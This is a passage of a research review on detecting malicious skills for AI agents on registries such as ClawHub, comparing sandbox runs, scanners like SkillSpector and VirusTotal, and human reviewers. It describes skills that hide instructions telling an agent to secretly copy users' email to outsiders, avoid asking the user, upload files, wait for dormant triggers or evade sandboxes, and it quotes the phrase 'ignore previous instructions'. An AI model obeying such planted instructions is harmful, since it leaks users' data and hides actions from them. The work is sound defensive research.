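Detectors have done much better than this on real registries. MalSkills flagged 620 of 150,108 skills, and its developers confirmed 400 of them (about 65%) as malicious. At the laboratory false-positive rate of 5%, it would have flagged about 7,500 honest skills. The rate may have been lower on the registries because the honest skills in the laboratory test were unusually easy to mistake for malicious ones, or because the developers ran MalSkills differently.

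The attention-based detector also flagged few skills on the registries, because Etteib and colleagues had set its threshold to avoid false alarms. At that threshold it had missed 10 of the 21 malicious skills in the laboratory. Nobody knows how many malicious skills either system missed on the registries, since reviewers checked only the skills the systems flagged.

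## Running skills in a sandbox to see what they do

Most detectors judge a skill by reading its files. A sandbox run records what the skill does, including which files it opens, which addresses it contacts and what it sends to them. Two 2026 studies by overlapping teams show what this record can add. The first relied almost entirely on reading files, and the second ran thousands of skills.

### Why suspicious patterns were not enough

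In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,132 skills they had collected in December 2025 from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. They used fixed rules and language models to search for 14 patterns, such as hidden instructions, disguised code and the collection of keys from environment variables. They found at least one pattern in 26.1% of the skills and described 5.2% (1,619 skills) as having high-severity patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent.

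That 5.2% depends on how they graded severity. Two researchers graded each pattern before looking at any skills, and each skill then received the grade of its worst pattern. Reading a stored access token counted as high severity, whatever the skill needed the token for. One of the paper's examples, from a real skill, is a function that fetches the token for an online portal, as any program that logs in to the portal must. The figure therefore shows how common certain patterns are, and their connection with intent was an assumption.

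The researchers read some of the skills themselves and found only partial support for this assumption. Of the 87 skills they considered riskiest, 23 (26%) had clear signs of malice, such as deceptive names or transfers to an attacker's server. The others could have been negligent or malicious. They also read 60 flagged security-testing skills and judged that about two-thirds were behaving as legitimate tools should.

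Researchers ran 25 of the skills they were most confident were malicious. Eighteen behaved as predicted, four gave unclear results, and three were false alarms, all of them security tools. But the predicted behaviour included reading credentials and contacting flagged addresses, which honest skills may also do.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu and colleagues, several of whom contributed to the earlier work, concede that it "cannot separate malicious intent from developer mistakes". The same line of code can come from either, and finding it does not show that it ever runs.

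### From 98,380 skills to 157

For the second study, the researchers collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries in January 2026 and narrowed them down in three steps.

| Stage | Skills left | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Did something suspicious when run | 762 | 0.8% |
| Confirmed as malicious by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |

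The first step used a revised list of 14 patterns, chosen to match known attacks. The list left out the most common fault in the earlier study's detailed sample, failure to specify the version of a software library. This may partly explain why only 4.4% of skills matched, compared with 26.1% before. The researchers did not run the other 94,093 skills in this search, so they would have missed any attack that matched none of the patterns.

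The researchers ran each of the 4,287 candidates three to five times in its own isolated container, with a limit of 60 seconds. They planted fake API keys in the container, along with fake versions of the SSH keys that programs use to log in to other computers. Monitoring software recorded network traffic, file access and the skill's requests to the operating system. The researchers tried each skill's documented commands, as well as typical, unusual and hostile requests that a language model had written from the skill's description.

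Four kinds of behaviour sent a skill on to the reviewers:

- sending a fake credential to an outside address
- contacting an undocumented address or sending unexpected data
- unpacking disguised code that revealed a hidden function
- unexpectedly seeking administrator privileges

Two of the researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that had shown such behaviour, and confirmed a skill as malicious only if both thought it was at least probably malicious. They report agreeing on 94.5% of skills, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. That rate implies about 42 disagreements across the 762 skills, but they describe resolving only nine. An appendix links the kappa to the 157 confirmed skills, so the 94.5% may not cover all 762.

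The reviewers judged that 605 of the skills that had done something suspicious, or 79%, were not malicious. Most were honest security tools, such as password managers and penetration-testing utilities. A smaller number contained unfinished or inactive code that did nothing malicious during the run. The sandbox greatly reduced the amount of reading, but its alarms still needed review.

### What a planted key can show

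Researchers can let a skill steal a fake credential because it has no value, and they know exactly what to look for in the network traffic. Chen and colleagues put a different marker in the fake keys for each skill so they could trace any leaked key to the skill and run that exposed it.

The most informative decoy is one that the skill has no reason to touch. Suppose a sandbox holds a fake weather key and a fake key to the user's cloud storage. If a weather skill sends the cloud key anywhere, its stated purpose doesn't explain why. The reviewer still has to work out the reason, because the author may only have been careless. A badly written error report, for example, can include every environment variable on the machine.

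Comparing how a skill behaves on ordinary and hostile inputs can help distinguish malice from carelessness. Chen and colleagues ran each skill three times with ordinary requests and three times with hostile text hidden in the material it processed. Of the skills they flagged, 237 leaked keys mainly when given the hostile text, and reviewers judged all of these careless. Another 91 leaked consistently in ordinary use and also under attack. Reviewers judged 72 of these malicious, compared with 11 of the 1,099 that leaked only in ordinary use. The pattern of leaks looks like a strong clue, but the reviewers could see it when they chose the labels, so the study does not test it independently.

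An agent may also do something harmful that the skill did not cause. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes a system that checks for this by running each task twice from the same starting point, once with the skill and once without. The system builds imitation services around the skill's advertised function and adds credentials and private files that the skill has no authority to use. It reports a harmful effect only if the effect was completed, did not occur in the run without the skill, and went beyond what the skill had declared. This is good evidence that the skill caused the harm, but not that the harm was intended, because a careless error report could also meet all three conditions.

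### Undisclosed behaviour and instructions to keep quiet

Liu and colleagues treat undisclosed behaviour as one of the main signs of intent. They found it in 115 of the 157 confirmed skills (73.2%). The two reviewers labelled a behaviour undisclosed only if both thought a reader could not infer it from the public documentation. Of these behaviours, 47.2% were connections to undocumented addresses, 18.4% were actions that happened only under certain conditions, 11.0% were disguised code, and 6.7% were instructions hidden in comments or formatting.

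The researchers' test catches behaviour that a skill's author left out of the documentation as well as behaviour the author hid. They argue that "benign developers have no reason to hide functionality", which is broadly true, but honest authors often leave things undocumented. Chen and colleagues blamed carelessness for most of the undeclared or unnecessary transfers they found. An undocumented address is therefore much weaker evidence of malice than an instruction concealed in invisible text, which takes some effort to write.

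The 73.2% also does not measure how well undisclosed behaviour predicts malice. The definition of malice already includes hidden functions, and the reviewers compared each skill with its documentation before deciding whether to confirm it, so they were bound to find many mismatches among the skills they confirmed. Liu and colleagues' finding that undisclosed behaviour rises from 0% of basic attacks to 100% of advanced ones is also circular, because they defined basic attacks as having none and advanced attacks as having some.

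Instructions to keep something from the user are harder to explain innocently. One email skill told the agent to add an outside address as a hidden recipient of the user's messages, without asking permission or mentioning it. Another barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions. An author who writes such an instruction has thought about what would happen if the user noticed. These instructions are strong evidence, but the researchers counted 20 of them, so most of the confirmed skills have none.

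The wording alone can still mislead. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that told the agent not to ask permission before moving to the third phase of a task. A detector treated this as an attempt to evade the user's control, but the line only kept a multi-step job moving, and few people want to approve every stage of a routine job. The important question is whether the user would have objected, as nearly everyone would if a skill sent their email to a stranger without telling them.

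Another confirmed skill was a copy of a legitimate one for making presentations. The two were 98.3% alike, but the copy had three extra lines telling the agent to run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to an outside server. The script alone might have passed for a poorly documented backup feature, but that is much harder to believe when comparison with the original shows that the upload was the main addition.

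### Two innocent acts that mean more together

Many legitimate skills read credentials, and many send data to an outside address, perhaps to measure usage. A skill that does both may be sending the credentials. Liu and colleagues argue that the combination signals an intent that neither act reveals alone, and support this with a count of the 157 confirmed skills.

| | Sends data out | Does not send data out |
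|---|---|---|
| Collects credentials | 58 | 43 |
| Does not collect credentials | 21 | 35 |

Skills that collected credentials were about 1.5 times as likely to send data out as those that didn't: 58 of 101 (57%) did so, compared with 21 of 56 (38%). The researchers describe transmission as 2.2 times more likely, which confuses odds with probability. Their figure is an odds ratio, 58/43 divided by 21/35, which the paper gives as 2.24.

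The association is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.09 to 4.66, and 1 would mean no association. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed, was 0.020. Liu and colleagues report that the association remains statistically significant after a correction for the 91 pairs of patterns in their data, but under the correction they name, the p-value would have to be below about 0.0005.

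A more basic problem is that the reviewers had already judged all 157 skills malicious. The odds ratio therefore shows only that the two behaviours tend to occur together in malicious skills. A reviewer would need the likelihood ratio, which compares how often the pair appears in malicious and honest skills, and the study did not measure it. The pair appeared in 37% of the confirmed malicious skills and in 46% of the honestly flawed skills that Li and colleagues examined. The two studies defined the behaviours differently, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but they give no reason to think the pair is rarer among honest authors.

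Harmless skills may well often both read a key and send data over the network, because the usual reason to read a key is to log in to an online service. The combination becomes informative when the skill's purpose explains each act separately but not the two together. For example, a note-taking skill might read an SSH key to sync notes with the user's own server, and might send usage statistics to its author. If the SSH key turns up in the statistics, neither purpose explains it. Placing a marked fake key in the sandbox can show directly that the skill sent the key, whereas seeing the skill read a key and send data cannot.

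### One publisher and the average of four flaws

A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 confirmed skills (54.1%). Each of the 85 imitated a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines. The publisher assured users that their credentials would never leave the machine, while the skills installed a program from a remote server. Imitating that many brands is good evidence that this publisher acted deliberately.

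The statistics treat the skills as 157 separate cases, but at least 83 of the 101 skills that collected credentials came from this publisher. The table of 58, 43, 21 and 35 therefore largely describes one person's or group's template, copied many times. This is a problem because the usual significance test assumes that the cases are independent. A study that counted publishers instead of skills would have far less data but a better basis for describing how attackers in general behave.

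The same publisher's skills raise the average number of flaws per skill to 4.03, a figure that Liu and colleagues read as a sign of intent. Those skills had 370 of the 632 flaws, or about 4.4 each, while the other 72 skills averaged 3.6.

In their sample, Chen and colleagues found 1,371 issues in 437 careless skills, an average of 3.1 per skill, and 337 in 83 malicious skills, an average of 4.1. The averages are hard to compare because they counted different kinds of fault in the two groups. But careless authors clearly do leave several faults in the same skill, so a reviewer who finds four learns little about why they are there.

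### How far the labels can be trusted

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 99.6% for their method, measured on 150 of their own confirmed skills and 150 skills that had never matched a suspicious pattern. The test was easy because it left out the penetration-testing tools and password managers that had caused most of the false alarms in the sandbox. When the two researchers checking the benign skills disagreed about one, they replaced it, which removed 12 more hard cases. The same two researchers also wrote the patterns, reviewed the skills and labelled the flaws, so a mistaken idea of malice could have affected every stage.

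Yang and colleagues, a separate team, later obtained the 157 skills from the original researchers and reviewed them by hand to check the labels. They confirmed 95 (61%) as malicious and judged 34 (22%) benign. They classed the other 28 as either "risky", for skills with legitimate intent but potentially harmful behaviour, or "suspicious", for skills whose intent they could not determine.

The second team may be wrong about some of the disputed skills. They report receiving the skills' instructions and files, whereas the first reviewers also had the sandbox logs, and some evidence may exist only in the logs. They also applied a strict definition that required a skill to show an intention to compromise its user. Even so, the two groups of specialists reached different conclusions about nearly two-fifths of the set, although the first pair had agreed closely with each other.

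The registries removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them. Liu and colleagues regard this as independent confirmation, since the registries could consult user reports, download logs and authors' histories. The removals lend the labels some support, because a registry could have refused to act on a report it thought was baseless. But the registries acted on evidence the researchers supplied, and they had reason to remove anything that looked dangerous, whether the cause was malice or a serious bug. The removed skills included 34 that Yang and colleagues later judged benign.

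### Skills that did nothing in 60 seconds

To find out how many attacks they had missed, Liu and colleagues had two researchers read a random tenth (413) of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. The researchers judged that eight (1.9%) were attacks the sandbox had missed because the harm needed more than one session. Another 20 (4.9%) were legitimate security tools. The other 385 (93.2%) contained "dormant triggers", code that runs only under conditions the sandbox had not met, such as a later date, a certain computer name or administrator privileges.

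An appendix to the paper calls these 385 skills "dormant malware". If that is correct, the main count is far too low, as the last row of this table shows.

| Skills counted as malicious | Number | Share of 98,380 |
|---|---|---|
| Those that Yang and colleagues upheld | 95 | 0.10% |
| Those that Liu and colleagues confirmed | 157 | 0.16% |
| The 157, plus missed attacks projected from the sample | About 235 | 0.24% |
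| All of these, plus every skill with a dormant trigger | About 4,080 | 4.2% |

The last figure is hard to believe. It would mean that about 95% of the skills matching a suspicious pattern were malicious, although reviewers had confirmed only 21% of those that went on to do something suspicious. The breakdown of the 413 also has no category for careless skills or ordinary honest ones, even though the patterns should have matched plenty of both, since they included reading API keys from environment variables.

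More likely, the researchers counted legitimate conditional code as dormant triggers. Programs often wait for a condition before acting. A backup skill may run only at midnight, and a deployment skill may act only on a company's live servers. A condition reveals little about intent unless the reviewer knows what happens when it is met, and a run that never meets it cannot show that.

The true number of malicious skills could therefore be higher or lower than 157. Liu and colleagues call 157 a lower bound because the sandbox missed some attacks, but the second review suggests that some of the 157 are not malicious. None of the four figures covers attacks among the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

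Some malicious skills wait for certain conditions before acting. One confirmed example would download a further program only outside working hours, on a computer whose name suggested a live server, and with administrator privileges. Two others stayed inactive until they received a particular codeword. Attackers can also write a skill that checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds them. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which describes another system for running skills in isolation, cautions that one run without malicious actions is not enough to call a skill benign. In that system, an AI agent carries out the skill's instructions and chooses which permitted actions to attempt, so it may ignore a harmful instruction and leave it untested.

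Longer runs would catch attacks that start after a few minutes, and Chen and colleagues allowed 120 seconds instead of 60. But more time would not expose an attack triggered by a codeword. To find it, a reviewer has to read the code, work out the trigger and run the skill again with that condition met.

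## Registry scanners compared with one another and with human reviewers

Koc and colleagues think running skills in a sandbox gives the most accurate picture of risk but is hard to do across a whole registry. In mid-2026, ClawHub relied instead on three scanners that read a skill's files and a language model that turned their results into a verdict. Koc and colleagues compared the scanners with one another, and Xiong and Zhang compared them with two human reviewers.

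### How ClawHub reaches a verdict

In February 2026, after attackers had used ClawHub to distribute known malware, it began scanning skills by sending each new one to VirusTotal. OpenClaw announced that it would automatically approve skills rated benign, add a warning to suspicious ones and immediately block malicious ones. It expected some false positives and invited skill authors to report them. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) reports that OpenClaw uploaded whole skills so that Code Insight, VirusTotal's AI tool, could assess what they did as well as match them against known malware.

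A few days earlier, VirusTotal (2026) had used Code Insight to examine ClawHub skills and divided the problem cases into hastily generated code published with little thought for security and skills that were "clearly and intentionally malicious". One publisher accounted for 314 of the analysed skills and had consistently used them to deliver malware.

Antivirus products also miss some of the problems that worried OpenClaw. A skill might claim to summarise a user's logs but send them elsewhere, or a well-meant skill might lead an agent to wipe a company's live systems by choosing the wrong option. OpenClaw first asked an AI agent to look for such risks, then added SkillSpector, a scanner that NVIDIA had built for agent skills. By the end of May, the process had four steps:

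1. An author submits a new version of a skill.
2. VirusTotal, SkillSpector and ClawHub's own static analysis each examine it.
3. ClawScan, an AI agent, reads their results along with the skill's origin, its metadata and any earlier moderation decisions.
4. ClawScan gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious, and writes a public summary called a Skill Card.

ClawScan used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 99.6% of the verdicts that Koc and colleagues studied. According to an earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the registry's guide for users, the main test is whether a skill's name, summary, requested authority and contents match what users would reasonably expect. WHYPER and CHABADA made a similar comparison for Android apps.

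The scanners check different things. VirusTotal runs a skill's files through about seventy antivirus engines and checks web addresses against lists of known bad ones. It is good at recognising known malware but poor at detecting whether a skill has more authority than it needs.

ClawHub's static analysis searches each skill's text and code for fixed patterns. Its most common findings were dangerous ways of running commands (1,428 skills), reading credentials from the environment (1,298) and secrets written into the files (1,219).

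The documentation for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* lists 64 patterns in 16 categories, including hidden instructions, excessive permissions and libraries with known flaws. SkillSpector searches every file using fixed rules, and a language model can then discard findings that appear mistaken in context. Scores run from 0 to 100. Each critical finding adds 50 points, each high-severity one 25, each medium one 10 and each low one 5. SkillSpector multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill includes executable scripts. Its recommendation for any score above 50 is not to install the skill.

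A legitimate weather skill could get SkillSpector's maximum score. Its script collects a key from the environment (25 points), sends data to an outside address (10) and passes a credential to the network (50). If all three rules fired and the language model did not overrule them, the total would be 85 × 1.3, or about 110, which is above the maximum. The score therefore measures exposure more than malice. ClawHub shows SkillSpector's findings as advice and does not block skills because of them.

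ClawHub has since changed its scanners. The newest version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists SkillSpector, Tencent's scanner A.I.G, and ClawScan's own analysis, but no longer lists VirusTotal. Users now see one of four main results (pass, review, warn or malicious) next to a separate rating of how much power the skill has. The two studies describe the earlier arrangement, and nobody has published a similar comparison for the new one.

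### How often the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues copied ClawHub on 31 May 2026 and analysed the latest versions of 67,453 skills. ClawScan had labelled 61.9% clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. The researchers counted either "suspicious" or "malicious" as a flag. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the registry, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static analysis 6.6%.

Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. The researchers had expected the scanners to flag many of the same skills.

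Much of this follows from how many skills SkillSpector flags. SkillSpector alone flagged 26,527 skills, 91% of all those flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal and the static analysis flagged too few skills to cover all of SkillSpector's, even if SkillSpector had also flagged every skill they did.

To allow for coincidence, Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of scanners:

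kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. VirusTotal and the static analysis gave the same answer for 87.4% of skills. Each leaves more than nine in ten skills unflagged, so they would agree on 86.7% even if they placed their flags at random. The kappa is (0.8742 − 0.8670) ÷ (1 − 0.8670), or 0.054.

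The table gives the kappa for each pair, the number of shared flags expected by chance, and the highest kappa the pair could have reached. The last two follow from how many skills each scanner flagged.

| Pair | Skills both flagged | Expected by chance | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 343 | 0.054 | 0.91 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
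| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 0.082 | 0.14 |

All three kappa values count as "slight" agreement on the usual scale. For the two pairs that include SkillSpector, this is partly unavoidable, because a scanner that flags half the registry cannot agree closely with one that flags a fifteenth of it. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that the static analysis flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged. The low kappa between VirusTotal and the static analysis is more informative, because they flagged similar numbers of skills and could have agreed almost completely, but mostly flagged different ones.

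Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different kinds of risk and that their disagreement does not indicate defects in any of them. Their employers run the registry and make SkillSpector, so this conclusion is convenient for them, though it may be correct. But a scanner that raised many false alarms would also overlap little with the others, and the published data contain no human labels that could show whether false alarms explain the disagreement.

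### Why SkillSpector flags so few malicious skills

The scanners' results look very different when the skills are grouped by ClawScan's verdict. Each percentage below is a share of the skills with a given verdict.

| Verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
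| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged three-quarters of the suspicious skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. VirusTotal flagged few of the suspicious skills and most of the malicious ones.

Koc and colleagues attribute the reversal to where the evidence is found. A program that steals passwords is usually in a bundled file, which antivirus engines scan. Excessive authority and poor disclosure show up in the instructions and declared capabilities, which SkillSpector's language model reads. On this account, a skill can easily warrant one flag without the other, because VirusTotal's flag means that a file resembles known malware, and SkillSpector's means that the skill could do a lot of damage or is poorly explained.

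This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why SkillSpector flagged malicious skills about a fifth as often as clean ones. If it were detecting something unrelated to malware, it should have flagged the two groups at similar rates. It may never have returned a result for many of the malicious skills. It had no usable result for 1,247 skills across the registry, and Koc and colleagues do not report how many of those were malicious. The 192 malicious skills without a SkillSpector flag could all be among them.

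VirusTotal's 72.8% is also weaker evidence than it looks. ClawScan received VirusTotal's result before giving its verdict, so the figure partly measures how much ClawScan relies on VirusTotal. Of the 5,225 skills VirusTotal flagged, ClawScan judged only 3% malicious, 62% suspicious and 35% clean.

For 50 of the malicious skills, no scanner had raised a flag. ClawScan judged them malicious from their origin, their metadata and the registry's moderation records. Such evidence can reveal intent when the files do not, for example when a publisher has a history of uploading malware. But a language model decided how much weight to give it, and no person checked the published labels.

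SkillSpector's scores match the division between clean and suspicious skills fairly well, averaging 22 for clean skills and 59 for suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues warn against treating this as independent confirmation, since SkillSpector and ClawScan both use language models and might share biases. They add that another model might draw the line between clean and suspicious elsewhere, which would affect far more skills than any change to the malicious label.

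Some of SkillSpector's findings separate the two verdicts better than others. It reported dangerous ways of running code in 5.2% of suspicious skills and 0.7% of clean ones, a sevenfold difference. For sending data out, which many honest skills have to do, the figures were 3.9% and 2.9%. (Koc and colleagues describe this finding as slightly more common among clean skills. That is true of the raw counts, but the registry has many more clean skills.)

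### Verdicts that do not follow the risk score

A skill's verdict can differ widely from what the scanners report. One skill connects an agent to a service that records the user's health. It handles biometric data and login tokens, and SkillSpector gave it the maximum score of 100. ClawScan classified it as clean because everything it does fits its declared purpose. Koc and colleagues think both results are right, since the score describes the risk the user accepts by installing the skill.

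By contrast, ClawScan marked the trusted maintainer's television remote control skill as suspicious because its Telegram commands were poorly documented. The skill also accepted commands through a channel on the local machine, and neither route had clear controls on who could use it.

ClawScan gave its harshest verdict to a browser tool that openly promotes ways around anti-bot defences. The skill advertises stealth browsers and connections that pass through other people's home networks. Koc and colleagues compare it to the hacking tools and potentially unwanted applications that antivirus companies label. Because ClawHub has no separate label for policy breaches, the 206 skills labelled malicious include some whose authors were not trying to harm the people who installed them. A detector for hidden theft trained on these verdicts would also learn to flag unwelcome tools that are openly described.

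A large number of findings does not determine the verdict either. OpenClaw mentions a skill that ClawScan rated only suspicious despite 173 findings from SkillSpector. Another skill was flagged by VirusTotal and contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions", which attackers use to take control of a model. It also stayed at suspicious pending human review.

### What two reviewers made of the same skills

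Xiong and Zhang tested three ClawHub scanners against human judgement. They used the registry's records from 22 June 2026, which included results from VirusTotal, a static scanner and one they describe only as based on a language model. All three gave usable results for 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, and all three flagged 446.

The researchers kept only skills whose current version matched, file for file, a public archive they had copied on 20 March, so that reviewers would see exactly the files the scanners had seen. This left 276 skills, 122 with at least one flag and 154 with none. They grouped the flagged skills by which scanners had flagged them, and the unflagged ones by how many sensitive capabilities their text suggested. They drew 180 skills at random from these groups, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, taking at least one from each group so that rare combinations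 were included. When they calculated error rates, they weighted each skill by the number of skills in the pool that it represented.

Two reviewers, with five and seven years of experience in software security, labelled all 180 skills separately and without seeing the scanners' results. For each skill, they chose to flag it, leave it unflagged or report insufficient evidence, and they recorded a recommended level of action, a level of risk and how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on 69 skills to flag and 111 to leave unflagged.

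Reviewers flagged a skill when they found a definite concern that a person should look into, such as a risk to privacy or money, whether or not the skill was malicious. If ClawHub's overall rate of 0.3% applied to these 276 skills, only about one would be malicious. The careless weather skill and a thief's version of it would both deserve a flag, so the study does not measure how well anyone can tell careless skills from malicious ones.

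Xiong and Zhang kept the reviewers' original labels but do not report how often they agreed before discussion. This matters because reviewers in other studies have sometimes disagreed sharply. In the study by Etteib and colleagues, for example, reviewers could not reach a decision on about a third of the skills. If the original labels in Xiong and Zhang's study often differed, another pair of reviewers might have settled on a different set of 69.

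The table compares the scanners with the reviewers' final judgements. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model scanner | 67.4% (56–78) | 61.1% (53–70) | 81.3% (76–87) |
| Static scanner | 74.8% (57–92) | 21.7% (17–27) | 95.4% (92–99) |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% (39–63) | 25.1% (19–31) | 84.5% (81–88) |

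The language-model scanner found the most skills that needed review, but it raised the most false alarms. The static scanner raised few false alarms but missed nearly four-fifths of the skills that the reviewers flagged. Its precision was the highest, though the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure that it is higher than the language-model scanner's.

These figures imply that about 39% of the skills in the pool needed review. A flag from VirusTotal raised the chance of a real concern only from 39% to 51%, while a flag from the static scanner raised it to 75%. The reviewers still found a concern in an estimated 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

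The reviewers were looking for any concern about privacy, disclosure or safeguards, and antivirus engines cannot detect most of those, so the results do not show that VirusTotal misses three-quarters of malware. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the real malicious skills in MalSkillBench. The precision figures do not apply to malware either, because with a base rate of 0.3% instead of 39%, the same error rates would give even the static scanner a precision of about 1%.

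The pool also held fewer than one in 200 of the skills that all three scanners had covered, and only those that had not changed between March and June. It could not include anything the registry had removed by June, so the most obvious attacks were probably missing. The confidence intervals account for the small sample but not for how the skills were selected, and Xiong and Zhang apply their figures only to the 276 skills.

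Most skills on ClawHub receive no visible human review. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.9% of the 65,175 skills listed in June had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.7% had a comment. Of the skills whose text they could analyse, 85% contained signs of at least one sensitive capability, most often running shell commands or using the network. They detected these signs by matching words and patterns. The high percentage suggests why a scanner that flags skills for having such capabilities will mark a large part of any registry.

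### A check by one group of users

People who use a scanner every day may see different problems than its maker or academic researchers do. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) describe a check at Workloft, which runs a fleet of AI agents. On 2 November they reported scanning 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files with SkillSpector, using only its fixed rules and switching off the language model meant to remove false alarms.

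The rules produced 276 findings rated high or critical. Alfred and Bob read them all and judged that none was malicious. Seven were accurate. Three of these concerned settings Alfred and Bob had deliberately left broad, and four concerned two older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file directly, a practice the pair had since abandoned. They considered the other 269 (97.5%) false positives.

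Some of these false alarms came from attempts to make agents safer. Some skills included the phrase "ignore previous instructions" in warnings not to obey it. Workloft's own security checks triggered the rules because they contained the credential patterns they were meant to block. Other false alarms came from documentation, test files and uninstall instructions. Etteib and colleagues also got false alarms from security text, although their detector used a language model to judge each passage.

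This is a small, informal check by one organisation, without a second set of reviewers. It also leaves out 5,174 findings that nobody reviewed, all from a single rule triggered by libraries bundled with two plugins. But unlike most researchers, Alfred and Bob did not have to guess the author's intent for thirty of the items, because those were Workloft's own skills.

They also wrote ten harmful skills to test the rules under a policy of blocking installation on any serious finding. The rules blocked nine of the ten but would also have blocked 41 of the 107 items that the check had found harmless. A harmful skill was therefore only about 2.3 times as likely to be blocked as a harmless one. SkillSpector's standard verdict, which depends on the total score, would have let four of the ten harmful skills through.

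Researchers have got harmful skills past scanners in published tests, and Unit 42 found harmful skills on ClawHub that had passed the registry's checks, so a clean verdict does not prove good faith. Workloft now runs the rules before installing any new skill. Because the rules often block harmless skills, Alfred and Bob treat a block as a reason to have a person review the skill, not as a reason to reject it.

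## Adding the source repository and a separate score for exposure

A person reviewing a blocked skill can look beyond its folder. Many skills belong to a larger GitHub project, which may explain why a skill reads a key or contacts an outside address. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested whether this context could clear skills that scanners had flagged. Pandey and colleagues instead gave each skill two scores, one for signs of malice and one for exposure, meaning how much damage its capabilities would allow.

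### How much the scanners flag

Holzbauer and colleagues collected 238,180 different skills from three registries (ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory) and from GitHub. They gathered the scan results that ClawHub and skills.sh publish, and ran two more tools, Cisco's skill scanner and a classifier based on OpenAI's GPT-5.3. The table shows the share of scanned skills that each tool flagged.

| Scanner | ClawHub | skills.sh |
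|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.93% | – |
| GPT-5.3 classifier | 38.8% | 27.28% |
| VirusTotal | 36.20% | – |
| Cisco's skill scanner | 16.74% | 14.04% |
| Agent Trust Hub | – | 13.76% |
| Snyk | – | 7.69% |
| Socket | – | 3.79% |

Even one scanner's flag rate can vary widely. VirusTotal flagged 36.2% of ClawHub skills here, but 7.7% of those in the copy of the registry that Koc and colleagues made at the end of May.

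All five tools had scanned the same 27,111 skills on skills.sh. At least one tool flagged 8,402 of them, but only one tool flagged each of 6,032, and all five flagged 33. If the tools had flagged skills at random at the rates in the table, there would probably not be even one skill that all five flagged. The 33 therefore have something in common, which could be malice or a feature that all five tools treat as suspicious.

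False alarms also accumulate across a project. At least one scanner flagged 19% of the skills on skills.sh, but 46% of the repositories (the folders in which GitHub keeps projects) contained a flagged skill. Among repositories with a skill that users had installed more than 1,000 times, the figure was 61%. At a flag rate of 19%, an author with ten unrelated skills has an 88% chance of at least one flag. A registry that held past flags against authors would penalize the most productive ones most.

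### Scoring a skill against its project

The researchers then tested whether flagged skills fitted the projects around them:

1. They kept skills that both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 classifier had flagged as serious. This gave 8,153 cases, each pairing a skill with a repository that contained it.
2. They dropped ClawHub skills, which came without a GitHub project, and skills in the top folder of a repository, which they could have judged only by metadata.
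3. They drew 3,000 of the remaining cases at random and managed to download the repositories for 2,887.
4. A language model compared each skill with the project's code and its README, the file that introduces the project. It considered whether they dealt with the same subject, whether their code was similar and whether the project itself looked malicious. This produced a codebase score.
5. The researchers calculated a metadata score from the project's size, age, activity, popularity and reported issues.
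6. They combined the two, giving the codebase score a weight of 70% and the metadata score 30%.

Suppose a flagged weather skill belongs to a small, new project for a weather app. If the project gets hypothetical scores of 80 for its codebase and 40 for its metadata, the combined score is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40, or 68. The skill's web requests now have an obvious explanation, and a reviewer can put the skill low on the list.

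Most of the real cases fitted their projects at least moderately. The average combined score was 58.5, and only 121 cases (4.2%) scored below 40. The skill's subject matched the project's well or fairly well in 72% of cases, though the code was similar in only 38.5%.

Holzbauer and colleagues report that 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. They counted a case only if the skill matched its project, the project looked suspicious, and the project was not a security tool. This count does not come from the combined score.

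That definition leaves out a hostile skill in an unrelated or nearly empty project, because the skill would not match the project. Such skills would more likely be among the 121 cases with low scores, and counting those as suspicious too would raise the total to as many as 136, or 4.7%. Most of the 121 may well be harmless, since beginners also publish skills in bare repositories, but a poor match is the warning sign that comparing a skill with its project ought to reveal.

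### What this shows about false alarms and missed attacks

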